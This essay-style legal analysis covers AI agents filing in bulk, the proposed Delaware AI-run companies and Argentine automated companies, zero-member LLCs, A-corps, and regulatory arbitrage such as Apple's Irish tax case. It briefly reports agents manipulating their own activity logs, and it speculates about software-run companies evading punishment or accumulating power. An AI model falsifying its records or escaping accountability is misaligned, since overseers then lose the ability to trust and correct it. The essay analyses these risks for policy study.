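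A trial judge ordered Twitter to pay, but the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit reversed the order in *Frazier v. X Corp* (2025), holding that a federal court may not order a company to pay fees in an arbitration that is already under way. The employees could advance the money themselves, or ask JAMS to end the proceedings and look for another remedy. In the formula, c is close to zero for a company that can refuse to pay without being punished. To prevent this, a California law in force since 2020 generally lets workers go to court if the company misses a payment deadline. Alsup held that the law came too late for the DoorDash couriers.

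### More people suing without a lawyer

People without lawyers are bringing a growing share of federal civil lawsuits. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) studied about 2.8 million civil filings from fiscal years 2008 to 2025, excluding prisoners' petitions. Self-represented plaintiffs brought 11.33 percent of the cases before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and 16.94 percent afterwards. In the final quarter of the data, they brought 22.3 percent. Lawyers filed slightly fewer cases after the release, so the increase isn't part of a general rise in litigation.

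The timing fits the spread of AI, because the share had barely changed in the previous 15 years. But Cohen-Sasson does not claim that AI caused the rise. The share climbed gradually after 2022 instead of jumping, so other trends over the same years, such as rising legal fees, could also explain it.

Cohen-Sasson then looked for signs of AI in 12,842 complaints, the documents that start a lawsuit. A complaint scored higher if its sentences were similar in length, if it used words typical of AI and if its vocabulary was varied. Some complaints from before ChatGPT also scored high, so the increase is more informative than the share itself. Among complaints that plaintiffs wrote freely instead of on a court form, the share that scored high rose by 13.9 percentage points.

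The flagged complaints cited more law than the others, but courts dismissed 61.1 percent of them, compared with 53.6 percent of the rest. These percentages come from only 2,317 closed cases, and timing may explain part of the gap. Flagged complaints became more common over the period, so they are newer on average. A newer case that has already closed must have ended quickly, and cases that end quickly are often dismissed. The plaintiffs' win rates did not differ clearly between the two groups.

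Even a complaint that fails takes up a court's time, and the other side often has to pay a lawyer to get it dismissed. Serial litigants don't seem to have filed most of the flagged complaints, since 79 percent came from people who hadn't appeared in the sample before.

An AI-run company would need a lawyer to file lawsuits in bulk in federal court. American companies, unlike individuals, cannot appear there without one, and the lawyer must sign each complaint and answer for it. An agent could draft 5,000 complaints overnight, but a lawyer who checked each one for only 15 minutes would need 31 working weeks.

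### Agencies that have to answer

A government agency usually can't pay people to go away, so bulk filings put a different kind of pressure on it. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, writes the limit as

V × L ≤ C

where V is the number of submissions, L the time needed to review each one properly and C the reviewers' total time. If V × L grows by 30 percent a year, doubling the number of reviewers delays the overload by only 2.6 years. Naito has not fitted the model to data from a real agency, and the growth rate is an illustration. The rule that a human must review each submission is one of several that rely on human limits on how much people can file.

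Who benefits from an overload depends on what happens when reviewers run out of time. At patent offices, the applicant may benefit. Naito cites evidence that examiners with fewer hours per application search less and grant more patents, and that more of these patents are invalid. In December 2025 Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications, about 2.7 times as many as in November, and the trade press linked the surge to AI drafting. If many of those applications succeeded because examiners were rushed, their owners would have gained undeserved exclusive rights without lying.

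Delay helps people who want things to stay as they are. American agencies generally have to invite comments on a proposed rule and respond to the significant ones, meaning those that raise a point that could change the rule. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court blocked a plan to reduce air pollution that drifts between states because it thought the Environmental Protection Agency had probably failed to properly answer one concern about whether the plan still made sense if some states dropped out.

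An agency can answer 20,000 copies of one letter with one paragraph, but 200 different, well-researched objections take far more work, and failing to answer one could get the rule struck down. So for comments, the N in the formula is the number of separate points, and one company can raise them all under its own name.

People have mostly tried cruder methods, such as faking public comments. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. It received more than 22 million comments, and New York's attorney general found in 2021 that nearly 18 million of them were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies had paid for 8.5 million. Contractors submitted many of these in the names of real people who hadn't agreed. On the other side, a college student used software to send 7.7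 million comments under invented names. An honest agent could instead find people who really objected, ask each of them why, and help them write 5,000 different comments that were all true.

A more recent dispute in Southern California is harder to classify. In June 2025 the board of the region's air regulator voted 7 to 5 against rules to phase out gas furnaces and water heaters, after receiving more than 20,000 comments opposing them. Journalists later reported that a consultant had organised the campaign using CiviClick, a platform that advertises its use of AI. When the regulator's staff contacted a small number of the supposed senders, at least three said they had not sent comments.

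There is therefore good evidence that the campaign used the platform. The reports don't show how many of the comments AI wrote, or how many people had their names used without consent, because three denials in a small sample could reflect either a few mistakes or a widespread practice. The comments may not have decided the vote, since businesses and local officials also opposed the rules. The campaign would have been honest if every sender had approved the message that AI drafted for them.

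Records requests are even cheaper to make. American federal agencies received about 1.5 million of them in the 2024 fiscal year, and normally have 20 working days to respond to each. A requester who doesn't get an answer in time can sue. Agencies may charge commercial users for searching and reviewing records, and may combine requests that someone has split up to avoid fees. But a company could afford those fees, and could use an agent to read the results and learn a lot about its competitors' contracts and inspections.

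Objections to permits could be the most useful filings for accumulating power, because they can delay a competitor's project. In Britain, a service called Objector uses AI to draft planning objections for £45. In California, anyone can comment on a large project's environmental report, the agency must answer in writing, and an objector who isn't satisfied can often sue. Suppose the software firm's agent read every permit application for a competing data centre and pointed out each real error in the noise and water estimates. The objections might delay the project by two years, even if each one improved it a little.

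Antitrust law allows much of this. In *California Motor Transport v. Trucking Unlimited* (1972), the Supreme Court let trucking companies sue a group of competitors that had allegedly opposed their licence applications whether or not it had grounds. But in 1993 the Court held that a lawsuit, whatever its motive, loses its protection from antitrust liability only if no reasonable person could expect it to succeed. An agent that filed only well-founded objections would therefore be acting legally, even if it filed them to slow a competitor down.

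### Defences and what they cost

Filing fees deter people who can't easily pay them, whether or not their claims are good. The $405 fee to start a civil case in federal court is little to a company trying to delay a $500 million data centre, but it would stop many people from suing over a lost week's wages. Waivers help those who can show they are poor, and in 2025 employees paid nothing in 35 percent of the closed AAA employment claims that had passed the procedural stage. People who earn slightly too much for a waiver bear most of the burden.

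Sanctions punish bad claims more directly. Federal rules require lawyers and self-represented parties to check that their claims have a basis, and forbid filing to harass someone or run up their costs. AAA arbitrators can make a claimant cover the company's fees if a claim is patently frivolous or meant to harass. But courts are reluctant to punish a sound claim because of its motive. In *Sussman v. Bank of Israel* (1995), a federal appeals court overturned sanctions against a lawyer, holding that a well-founded complaint doesn't become improper just because one of its aims was to embarrass the other side. Harsher sanctions would scare off people with new or hard-to-prove claims. The federal rule was stricter from 1983 to 1993, and judges used it disproportionately against civil-rights plaintiffs.

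Courts can require people who repeatedly sue without good reason to get permission before suing again. In California, a person can qualify as a "vexatious litigant" by losing five cases in seven years without a lawyer. An agent that filed sound claims would rarely lose that often, and if it helped 5,000 people file once each, none of them would come close to five losses. This requirement mainly affects individuals with a long record of losing, who then face an extra hurdle even when they have a good case.

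AI could also screen the filings. Naito objects that an AI judging their content can make the same kinds of errors as the AI that wrote them, and that having humans check its decisions uses up the time the screening was supposed to save. A screener might also learn to distrust the style of AI writing. That would be unfair to many people, since courts did not dismiss nearly four in ten of the closed cases that Cohen-Sasson flagged. Someone who writes poor English may have used AI only to explain a real grievance clearly.

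Naito would instead limit how much enters review and charge by features anyone can count, such as pages or the number of claims in a patent application. Submissions above the limit would wait. This needs no judgement about honesty or merit, so it would also slow an agent whose filings were all true. But a person with an urgent claim could wait behind a company's thousand routine ones, and the fees could be higher for complicated cases, which aren't necessarily weak.

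Checking whether claims are true or well founded does little against sound claims filed in bulk. Reducing the cost of answering them works better. If AI drafts a company's replies, that cost falls, although the fees and the arbitrators' time remain. In November 2025 the AAA began to offer an AI arbitrator for some construction disputes that need no hearing, with a human reviewing its decisions.

Grouping similar claims reduces the cost further. A class action would have settled the DoorDash couriers' common questions once instead of 5,010 times, but DoorDash had banned class actions. Many companies now write test-case clauses into their contracts instead, so that a few claims go first and everyone else has to wait for the results before filing. Several courts upheld such clauses in 2025, but in *Rios v. HRB Digital* a federal judge in California noted that one of them gave claimants no way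 to leave the process if the first cases took too long.

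## Companies run by AI: the Delaware and Argentine proposals

Every agent described so far has relied on a person or company. Andon Labs signed the lease for Luna's shop, and a lawyer would have to sign any federal lawsuit filed by an AI-run company. In 2026 officials in Delaware and Argentina proposed new kinds of company that an AI agent itself could manage. The company would be a legal person, so it could own whatever its agent earned. Delaware's proposal is still a draft, and Argentina's was in committee in late September.

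### Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company

Delaware has nearly 2.3 million registered businesses, including more than two-thirds of the Fortune 500, according to *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026). Several states already recognise businesses governed through blockchain software, but Delaware's proposal would allow an AI agent to be a company's manager.

The Delaware General Assembly's draft bill, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), would create the Artificial Intelligence Company, or AIC. Each AIC would have one owner, called the member, who would supply its capital and designate an AI agent to run the business. The business could be anything lawful except banking. The AIC itself could own property, make contracts, sue and be sued.

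Under the draft, the company owns the assets, and only the member can start a lawsuit in the company's name. An agent that wanted to sue a competitor would first have to persuade its member. WHYY's *‘Not putting brakes on’*, however, describes the agent as able to own assets and file lawsuits.

The agent would have to document everything it does in signed records. The member would keep these for at least two years after the trial ends and show them to the state on request. Journalists and competitors couldn't see what the state collects, because the draft exempts it from Delaware's freedom of information law.

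Before dealing with anyone, an AIC would have to disclose who its member is, that the member has limited liability, that Delaware doesn't endorse the business, when the test will end and where to complain. It could deal only with organisations. Quinn introduces the proposal with Luna's shop in San Francisco, but a shop that sells candles to passers-by couldn't take part.

At first, AICs would exist only in a "regulatory sandbox", a supervised trial in which the state can exempt approved businesses from some of its rules. The sandbox would run for 30 months, each test could last up to 24 months, and the law would expire after 36 months unless legislators extended it. A committee with ten voting members, including the chief justice of Delaware's Supreme Court or a designee, would decide which businesses to admit, and nobody could appeal its decisions to a court. Disputes over an AIC's deals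 would go to the Court of Chancery, whose rulings the Supreme Court reviews, so the chief justice could hear a case about a company he had voted to admit.

Courts often have to decide what a company knew and intended, which is difficult if no person made the decision. Under the draft, a court would presume that an AIC knows any fact its agent holds or can derive from its "structure, abilities, and training", and that the agent intended any consequence an ordinarily prudent person could have foreseen. Suppose an agent writes a contract with a harmful effect that the agent could work out but no lawyer would notice. A court would presume that the AIC knew about the effect, but not that the agent intended it.

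The draft sets a minimum for an AIC's capital but no maximum. An AIC must stay within its stated purpose, so one that sells bookkeeping software couldn't start buying land beside substations. The member can rewrite that purpose, but during the trial it must stay within what the committee approved. As a stronger check on growth, the Secretary of State could suspend an AIC and order its dissolution for conduct "harmful to the interests of this State or its residents", even if the AIC had broken no law. In earlier cases, most limits on lawful accumulation came from competitors, costs or voters, whereas this power would let an official stop it directly. The power would end with the trial unless Delaware kept it in a permanent law.

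### When the member has to pay

An AIC is "adequately capitalized" only if it can pay its debts on time, has enough money for its line of business and can continue operating. It must also meet two numerical tests:

total assets > total liabilities + M

cash ≥ M

Here M is a minimum that the Secretary of State would set, and cash includes safe short-term investments. Suppose M is $100,000 and an AIC has $150,000 in cash, $900,000 worth of servers and $800,000 in debts. It passes, because its assets of $1,050,000 exceed the required $900,000. A customer then brings a claim that could cost it $200,000. Possible debts count as liabilities, so if the whole claim counts, the AIC now needs more than $1,100,000 in assets, and the member has to put in at least another $50,000.

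The table shows how the Delaware General Assembly draft would treat the member in different situations.

| Situation | Would the member have to pay? |
|---|---|
| An adequately capitalised AIC breaks a contract | Generally not |
| The AIC lacked enough capital when it caused harm | Possibly, and creditors can demand the missing capital |
| The member used the AIC for fraud, or for conduct it should have known was illegal | Yes |
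| The member allowed business it should have known was outside the AIC's purpose | Yes |
| The member took out money, knowing that this left the AIC short | Yes, up to the excess |
| The member was careless in its own right | Possibly, under ordinary law |

The draft is unclear about the most important case, in which an AIC with enough capital makes a mistake and loses a lawsuit for, say, $20 million. Under one section, the member isn't liable for the company's debts, "by way of contribution or otherwise". Under another, the member must keep adding money as needed to keep the company adequately capitalised, and a third lets creditors enforce this. Read literally, the last two sections could make the member pay nearly the whole $20 million, and limited liability would mean very little. A court would probably try to preserve limited liability, since it is the main reason to form such a company,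 but legislators would do better to settle the question themselves.

### Objections to the Delaware plan

A lawyer at the Delaware firm Richards, Layton & Finger drafted the bill. In July, Delaware's Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, announced the plan in a Fortune article (2026) written with John Nay, who ran the lobbying experiment with an OpenAI model. Nay now heads Norm Ai, which leads the partnership developing the framework for businesses to take part. Delaware paid Norm Ai $10,000 for consulting in September, according to Delaware Public Media's *Congressional oversight committee questions Delaware's work on Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026).

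On 26 October, James Comer, the Republican chairman of the U.S. House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer, with concerns that AICs could protect powerful AI companies and their investors from responsibility for "reckless harmful actions". He also raised the risk of regulatory capture, in which businesses shape rules to keep out competitors. WHYY's *U.S. House Oversight Committee questions Delaware’s lack of transparency on AI-run companies* reports that Comer asked for documents going back to January 2025, including "internal AI chat logs", by 9 November. Meyer dismissed the letter as electioneering, since midterm elections were five days away.

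Comer's letter may not lead to much, because Democrats take over the House and its subpoena power on 3 January 2027 (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*). But some Democrats share his concern. Frank Burns, a Democratic state representative in Delaware, told Delaware Public Media that protecting owners would encourage them to use riskier models. The state's AI Commission also had questions about the draft in October, and by 19 November nobody had introduced it in the legislature, which returns in January.

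Legal scholars have made similar objections. David Hoffman of the University of Pennsylvania said the plan "seems like a solution in search of a problem" and worried about "outsourcing liability". Christopher Bruner of the University of Georgia saw no overall plan for dealing with the harm AI-run companies might do. Andrew Baker of the University of California, quoted in TechRadar's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run*, expected a liability shield that was too generous and poorly justified. Patibanda-Sanchez replied that Delaware wants to define who is liable, not remove liability.

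Hoffman's first point is strong, because the owner of an ordinary Delaware company can already follow an AI agent's advice on everything. The comparison with ordinary companies also weakens the objection about liability, since their owners already have limited liability and no minimum capital to maintain. The draft would add one protection for AIC members. Courts sometimes hold an owner liable because the company was the owner's tool or acted as the owner's agent. Under the draft, neither argument alone would make a member liable if the AIC had enough capital when it caused the harm.

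*AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026), from the Canadian law firm Fasken, raises a more basic objection. Managers obey the law partly because they have consciences and fear losing their jobs, reputations or freedom. An AI manager has no career or freedom to lose. Fasken also asks whether the activity records would be reliable, given recent reports of agents manipulating logs. Under the draft, the agent writes its own records, so someone would need to check them against evidence it can't alter, such as bank statements and recipients' copies of its messages.

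Accounts of the proposal mention two safeguards that the June text doesn't require, though officials could add them as rules or conditions. Krista Griffith, a legislator who worked on the draft, told Delaware Public Media that an attorney would review the logs. Fasken says that an AIC's software would have to check each action against built-in limits before taking it.

According to Spotlight Delaware (2026), supporters want to learn how autonomous businesses operate. Fasken says they also fear that such businesses will otherwise move offshore. A trial limited to organisations, with records and an end date, would be a fairly cautious way to learn. But the businesses that apply will presumably be those most willing to accept inspection, so good results might be weak evidence about the others.

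### Argentina's "non-human corporation"

President Javier Milei described a more radical plan in the Financial Times in June. AI agents or robots would manage a "non-human corporation", which would have its own legal personality and limited liability. It could have human shareholders but wouldn't need any, according to A24's *En una columna del Financial Times, Javier Milei defendió el desarrollo*. Milei also promised to leave AI unregulated.

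His government's bill is less radical. According to the text quoted in Ámbito's *Javier Milei impulsa proyecto para crear empresas sin trabajadores*, it defines a "Sociedad Automatizada", or automated company, as any permitted type of company that pursues its business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents, without needing employees or "human resources for its ordinary operation". Such a company must declare this in its bylaws and include "Automatizada" in its name.

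The definition excludes employees but not shareholders or directors. The bill reportedly still requires a human administrator, which would fit current Argentine company law, under which a corporation's director holds the post personally and can't delegate it. La Nación's *Las incógnitas y oportunidades alrededor de las sociedades administradas por IA* (2026) likewise calls the companies semi-autonomous. If these descriptions are right, an automated company would be much like an ordinary one with no staff, and its administrator could be held accountable for the company's actions.

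A second form in the bill, the decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), comes closer to what Milei described. A DAO runs on rules written into software. El País' *Milei busca presentar a Argentina como un “campo de experimentación”* says its governance would depend on a protocol that AI agents might create. If the bill let a DAO operate without a human owner or administrator, an agent could control one, with fewer people able to stop it than in a Delaware AIC.

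The government sent the bill to Congress in late May, according to Gestión's *Milei entra en disputa por su defensa en otorgar personalidad jurídica* (2026), and committees were still discussing it in late September. It builds on academic work by Emiliano Kargieman, who runs the satellite company Satellogic. A separate bill, the "Súper RIGI", offers tax breaks to large investors in industries including AI. El Destape searched that bill for the non-human corporation and found only conventional company forms, as reported in *Milei impulsa un plan de empresas “sin humanos”*.

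### Can the state punish a company without people?

The historian Yuval Noah Harari replied to Milei in the Financial Times on 7 June. According to Letra P's *Javier Milei, las sociedades sin humanos y los peligros que marcan referentes*, he warned that AI-run companies might create enormous wealth but would also give AI access to financial, economic and political systems. In the dispute that followed, Harari argued that the threat of prison can't deter software. Milei answered that the state can fine a registered company, seize its assets or dissolve it.

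Milei has a point, because fines influence ordinary companies even though nobody can imprison them either. But the bill makes AI-run companies pay for harm out of their own assets, which limits how much a fine can deter them. Suppose an AI-run company with $1 million could gain $3 million by breaking the law, with an even chance of a $10 million fine. The expected fine is $5 million, which is more than the gain, but the company would have only $4 million to lose. On average, it would end up with $2 million if it broke the law and $1 million if it obeyed. Human-run companies have the same incentive, but their managers also have to consider prison.

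Dissolving a company doesn't remove the software that ran it, and a copy could run another company the next day. The penalty therefore works best against an agent that still has a lot of money in the dissolved company. An agent that had already paid out the profits would lose little. Delaware's draft partly addresses this by banning payouts that would leave an AIC short of capital.

Harari's worry about political and economic influence is harder for Milei to answer, because fines and seizures generally require an offence. A company commits no offence by getting rich from selling good software and funding a ballot measure under its own name.

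### Companies with no members

Some lawyers think an AI system could already control an American company without any human owner. The law professor Shawn Bayern argued this in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014). A limited liability company, or LLC, protects its owners from its debts and lets them choose most of its rules in an operating agreement. Its owners are called members. Bayern's method has four steps:

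1. A person forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The person adopts an operating agreement for it.
3. The agreement says that the LLC will do whatever a particular piece of software decides.
4. The person leaves, and the LLC carries on without members.

The LLC would still be a legal person, so the software could use it to own property and make contracts. But LLC laws are generally written for companies with members, and a model law that many states have followed dissolves an LLC after 90 days without any. Bayern argued that an operating agreement could override this rule, because the model law doesn't list it among the rules that members can't change. If a state required members, two LLCs could each become the only member of the other, and their human founder could then leave both.

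Critics such as the lawyer Matthew Scherer doubted that courts would accept this. Legislators designed LLCs for people who want to do business, and a judge could reasonably conclude that they never meant a gap in a list of exceptions to allow a company without owners. Many states' laws also differ from the model law. Under Delaware's current law, for example, an LLC with no members dissolves unless someone is admitted as a member in time to continue it.

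The critics are probably right that a court would hesitate, but an AI agent doesn't need an LLC with no human members. It would have nearly as much control over an LLC whose human member approved its decisions without reading them. However, that member could change their mind, or a court could order them to act.

Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, found Bayern's argument alarming. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), he warned that software in control of a company could use the company's rights, including its right to own property and perhaps its right to spend money on elections. It could also form more companies and put other software in charge of them. LoPucki expected companies run by software to do best in crime and terrorism, where being undeterred by punishment gives software the greatest advantage over people. He doubted that governments could prevent this, since they often don't know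 who controls a company and states compete to attract new companies.

It isn't clear that such companies would do best in crime. A criminal company still needs banks, suppliers and computers, which police can watch or seize, and criminals can already hide behind companies with human owners. Honest business offers far more money and no police attention. LoPucki also wrote before any software could run a company for long. Agents can now do so in a simulation, but their record in real shops is still poor.

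The Delaware General Assembly draft blocks most of Bayern's method. An AIC without a member must close, and its operating agreement can't override this rule. An AIC also can't be the member of another AIC. But the draft allows an ordinary Delaware LLC to be an AIC's member, and nothing in it clearly stops the AIC from owning that LLC. On a literal reading, an AIC could own the LLC that owns it. The sandbox committee would probably refuse to admit such a pair, but a permanent law would need to ban indirect ownership too.

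### Did Manfred form an Ohio company?

In May 2026 an AI agent called Manfred reportedly formed a company in Ohio. Current agents can easily do much of that work. Ohio accepts the founding document for an LLC online for a $99 fee, and the form takes a few minutes to fill in.

But Ohio law lets only a "person" form an LLC, meaning a human or a legal entity, so an AI agent can't form one. The LLC must also appoint a statutory agent to receive legal papers. The statutory agent must be an Ohio resident or a business with an address in the state, and must accept the appointment. To get a federal tax number, the company must name a human "responsible party" who has their own taxpayer number. A bank will generally also want to identify at least one person who controls the company before opening an account.

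If people or existing companies took on these roles, they legally formed the company and Manfred did the paperwork. Otherwise, the filing presented software as a person and was defective. The public filing alone can't show how much Manfred decided, because Ohio doesn't require founders to list an LLC's members or describe who makes its decisions. Anyone making the stronger claim would need to show who signed, who had access to the bank account and whether anyone could overrule the agent. Luna's title of "Owner" at Andon Market raises the same questions.

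The human step in forming a company also does little to limit accumulation. It takes perhaps an hour, and one willing person could do it for hundreds of companies. Running those companies used to take far more human time than founding them, so nobody had much reason to limit how many one person could found. Delaware's sandbox would be stricter, because the committee would have to approve each new kind of test.

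### A-corps

If thousands of copies of an agent are at work and one defrauds someone, it can be hard to tell which agent did it, or what counts as one agent. A copy can split into ten, switch to a new underlying model or delete itself. In *How to Count AIs* (2026), the legal scholars Yonathan Arbel, Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein distinguish the problem of connecting an AI's action to a human who can answer for it from the problem of telling AI agents apart, so that a penalty falls on the one that caused the harm.

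Their solution is the "A-corp", short for algorithmic corporation, a company that humans would own and AI agents would run. It could hold property, make contracts and appear in court. Registration would solve the first problem, because a victim could look up the A-corp and find its owner.

Control over money would solve the second problem. Suppose an A-corp has $1 million and an account for renting computers. Any agent with the passwords can spend that money, so the agents in charge have a reason to keep out any agent that would spend it on something else. They also have a reason to keep out careless agents, because the A-corp pays for the damage. Arbel and colleagues expect each A-corp to end up under the control of agents with roughly the same goals. A court could then fine the A-corp without deciding how many agents were inside, and know that the loss would matter to whoever was running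 it.

This is a clever answer to Harari's objection, since it gives software something to lose. It works only if agents plan ahead and care about keeping resources, which is uncertain for current systems. Agents would also have to do business through A-corps instead of working unregistered. Other businesses could encourage this by refusing to deal with any agent that couldn't name its A-corp.

Counting A-corps could still understate how concentrated power is. If copies of one agent ran fifty A-corps, a register would list fifty businesses, but they might all make the same choices, as the copies trading novelty cryptocurrencies did. Fines also work only if an A-corp has assets, so the scheme controls agents by letting them manage wealth. That tradeoff is reasonable if the main danger is fraud or accidents, and it partly resembles the case for AI rights as a safety measure. But the scheme does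 not limit an A-corp that keeps growing without causing harm that anyone can sue over.

### States that deny AI legal personality

Some American states have instead passed laws against AI personhood. Idaho passed a law in 2022 that denies personhood to AI, animals, inanimate objects and parts of the environment. North Dakota excluded a similar list from its legal definition of a person in 2023. Utah went further in 2024 and banned government bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood for AI, and for things like plants, bodies of water and the weather. As these lists suggest, legislators were also worried about campaigns to give rights to rivers and animals.

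These laws would prevent a court from treating an agent as the owner of a bank account, but they don't clearly stop an agent from running a company that owns one. An AIC from Delaware might well be able to trade in Utah, because Utah would be recognising the company, not the agent that manages it.

A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would declare AI systems nonsentient and ban them from owning property or serving as a company's officer, director or manager. The human manager of an Ohio company could still approve everything an AI agent recommended.

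## Choosing where the rules are lightest: Apple in Ireland

Utah refuses to treat an AI system as a person, while Delaware may soon let one manage a company, so anyone founding an AI-run company would prefer Delaware. Lawyers call this regulatory arbitrage, which means arranging an activity so that lighter rules apply to it. For more than two decades Apple used it to avoid tax on almost all the profit from its sales in the European Union. The Irish tax authorities had approved the arrangement, but in 2024 the EU's highest court confirmed that Apple owed Ireland about €13 billion.

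### Profits that no country taxed

Apple used two subsidiaries incorporated in Ireland, of which Apple Sales International was by far the more important. The European Commission's *State aid* (2016) explains how the arrangement worked:

1. Apple's American parent company let the subsidiaries use its intellectual property outside North and South America. In return they paid part of its research costs, about $2 billion in 2011.
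2. Apple Sales International bought finished products from manufacturers and resold them across Europe, Africa, the Middle East and India. Someone who picked up an iPhone in a Paris shop was legally buying it from the company in Ireland, so the profit appeared there.
3. The company divided this profit between its branch in Cork, where its employees worked, and a "head office".
4. Ireland taxed the branch's share. The head office had no staff, premises or location, and no country taxed its share.

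In 2011 the company made about €16 billion, but Ireland treated only around €50 million of it as taxable. The company paid less than €10 million in tax, an effective rate of about 0.05 percent, while Ireland's normal rate was 12.5 percent. The Commission found that the company's effective rate fell from 1 percent in 2003 to 0.005 percent by 2014, or €50 on every million euros of profit.

The head office escaped tax because Ireland and the United States used different rules to decide a company's tax residence. The United States looked at where a company was incorporated. Ireland usually did too, but made an exception for some companies that traded in Ireland under foreign management. Apple's two subsidiaries were incorporated in Ireland but managed by executives in California, so neither country treated them as tax resident. *Commission Decision (EU) 2017/1283* (2017) calls them "stateless"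 for tax purposes.

That decision also quotes Irish officials' notes of the negotiations over the branches' share. In 1990 Apple's tax adviser mentioned that the company was the largest employer in the Cork area. He offered to pay tax on $30 million to $40 million of profit from the other subsidiary, which made computers, and "confessed that there was no scientific basis for the figure". The officials eventually agreed to a formula based on the branch's costs, with a lower percentage above a certain level to encourage Apple to keep expanding. For Apple Sales International, the taxable profit was 12.5 percent of the branch's running costs. Because the formula didn't depend on sales, the taxable profit barely changed when the iPhone greatly increased the actual profit. In 2007 Apple's adviser proposed a revised formula, and the officials accepted it within a week.

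Apple said that most of its profit came from work done in the United States and that it had only postponed paying American tax. This was partly right. After Congress imposed a tax on past foreign profits in 2017, Apple said it expected to pay about $38 billion.

### Why Ireland's approval didn't protect Apple

EU countries set their own tax rates, but they may not favour selected companies. In August 2016 the Commission decided that Ireland had done so, because a head office with no staff could not have earned billions of euros. It ordered Ireland to collect up to €13 billion plus interest for the years 2003 to 2014. Ireland and Apple both appealed. Apple has always said that "there has never been a special deal", quoted in The Independent's *Ireland ‘will respect’ ruling to claim 13bn euro from Apple*. During the appeals the money stayed in an escrow account, which held almost €13.8 billion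 at the end of 2023, according to The Irish Times' *EU top court ruling paves way for Apple to pay Ireland* (2024).

A lower EU court annulled the Commission's order in 2020, and the Court of Justice restored it in September 2024. *Tax rulings* (2024), from the Court of Justice of the European Union, explains that Ireland should have compared what the Cork branches did with what the subsidiaries' own head offices did, without counting the work Apple's executives did for the parent company in California. The head offices did almost nothing, so the profit belonged to the branches. *The Apple judgment* (2024), a commentary by the law firm Eubelius, notes that countries remain free to define taxable income and that Ireland's mistake was misapplying its own tax law.

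A company can therefore follow a state's rulings and still lose when a higher authority finds them unlawful. EU law generally doesn't protect a company that relied on such a ruling if the state never reported it to the Commission. An agent instructed to obey the law would need to check both what an official had promised and whether the official had the power to promise it.

Apple still had little financial reason to regret the arrangement. State aid rules impose duties on governments, so Apple had committed no offence under them and paid no fine. eolas Magazine's *Apple must pay €14.1 billion to Ireland in ‘final judgement’ decision* puts the bill at €13.1 billion in tax and just over €1 billion in interest. Apple also kept its savings from before June 2003, because the Commission can only go back ten years. Apart from the interest and legal costs, it ended up about where it would have been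 had it paid the normal rate from 2003. If nobody had challenged the rulings, it would have kept all the savings. The rulings were not public, and the Commission could only have learned of them from a US Senate hearing in 2013, 22 years after the first ruling. An agent that considered only the money would probably have taken the same deal.

### Uber and the taxi rules

Apple got lighter rules mainly by choosing where to locate its activity. A company can also get them by changing the legal category its activity falls into. Apple did this on a small scale by giving a company in the British Virgin Islands one share in each of several Irish subsidiaries, which allowed those subsidiaries to keep their accounts private.

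Uber's business depended on how the law classified it. It described itself as a technology company that connected passengers with independent drivers, and so claimed that it didn't need a taxi company's licences or owe drivers the minimum wage as an employer would. Courts often disagreed. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2017 that Uber provided a transport service, and the UK Supreme Court held in 2021 that its drivers were workers entitled to the minimum wage. In California, Uber and other app companies responded to a law with a similar effect by spending more than $200 million on a ballot measure that let them treat drivers as contractors. Voters approved it in 2020.

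Uber also used timing, acting before a rule existed. Taxi laws predated smartphone apps, so it was often unclear how the laws applied to Uber. In 2013 California's regulator created a category for ride-hailing companies, with its own insurance rules and background checks. By then Uber had been carrying passengers there for three years.

Acting early also helps because lawmakers tend to spare existing arrangements. When Ireland stopped new companies from being tax resident nowhere, it gave older ones until the end of 2020 to adjust. An agent that read every draft law could legally set up such a company the week before the change took effect.

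*Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (Barry and Pollman, 2016) describes companies that go further and make changing the law part of their business plan. They enter a market without asking permission, grow until they are "too big to ban" and then mobilise their customers. In 2015 New York's mayor, Bill de Blasio, proposed to limit Uber's growth. Uber added a "de Blasio" button to its app, which showed a forecast 25-minute wait for a car and led to a petition. City hall received more than 20,000 emails in five days and dropped the plan. New York limited new licences in 2018, but let the tens of thousands of cars already on the road continue. An honest agent could also ask its customers to write to the mayor, but it could show them the 25-minute wait only if it believed the forecast.

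Barry and Pollman think such companies can help overturn laws that benefit a small group at everyone else's expense, such as the limit on taxi licences. They also warn that the companies pursue their own interests, which may differ from the public's. *Lawbreaking as Lawmaking* (2024) argues that these campaigns offer overlooked opportunities for democratic feedback.

Uber sometimes broke the law. In December 2014 it started operating in Portland, Oregon, without the permits the city required, and the city sued. It also used a program called Greyball to identify officials who might be trying to catch its drivers and show them a fake version of the app. An honest, law-abiding agent therefore couldn't expect to achieve as much by moving early as Uber did, because illegal trips helped Uber grow too big to ban.

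Tesla is a better model for such an agent. Many American states required carmakers to sell through independent dealers, and larger carmakers had failed for decades to weaken these laws. Tesla planned from the start to sell directly to customers. It obeyed the law in each state, which was slower than ignoring it. It won a case in the highest court of Massachusetts and an exception in Maryland, but dealers kept it out of several other states.

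### A company with nobody to relocate

A person who wants another country's tax rate usually has to live there, and a company may have to persuade its staff and their families to move. But an AI agent can run in any country with enough computers.

If an AI agent runs a company, it could be hard to say where the company is resident for tax. In *De Beers v Howe* (1906), Britain's highest court held that a company resides where it is really controlled. De Beers mined diamonds in South Africa, but it owed British tax because its directors controlled it from London. If an agent ran a company from data centres in three countries, and the owner, in a fourth, approved its decisions without reading them, a court would probably go by the owner's location. But if each country applied a different test, the company could end up with no tax residence anywhere, as Apple's subsidiaries did.

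Apple lost the argument partly because nobody worked at its head offices. An AI agent on a server in Bermuda could manage a group's patents by negotiating licences, watching for infringements and keeping full minutes. The group could then claim that it earned the profit in Bermuda. Tax officials could reply that moving software from one server to another takes a few minutes and changes nothing about how the group makes money. No court has had to decide this yet.

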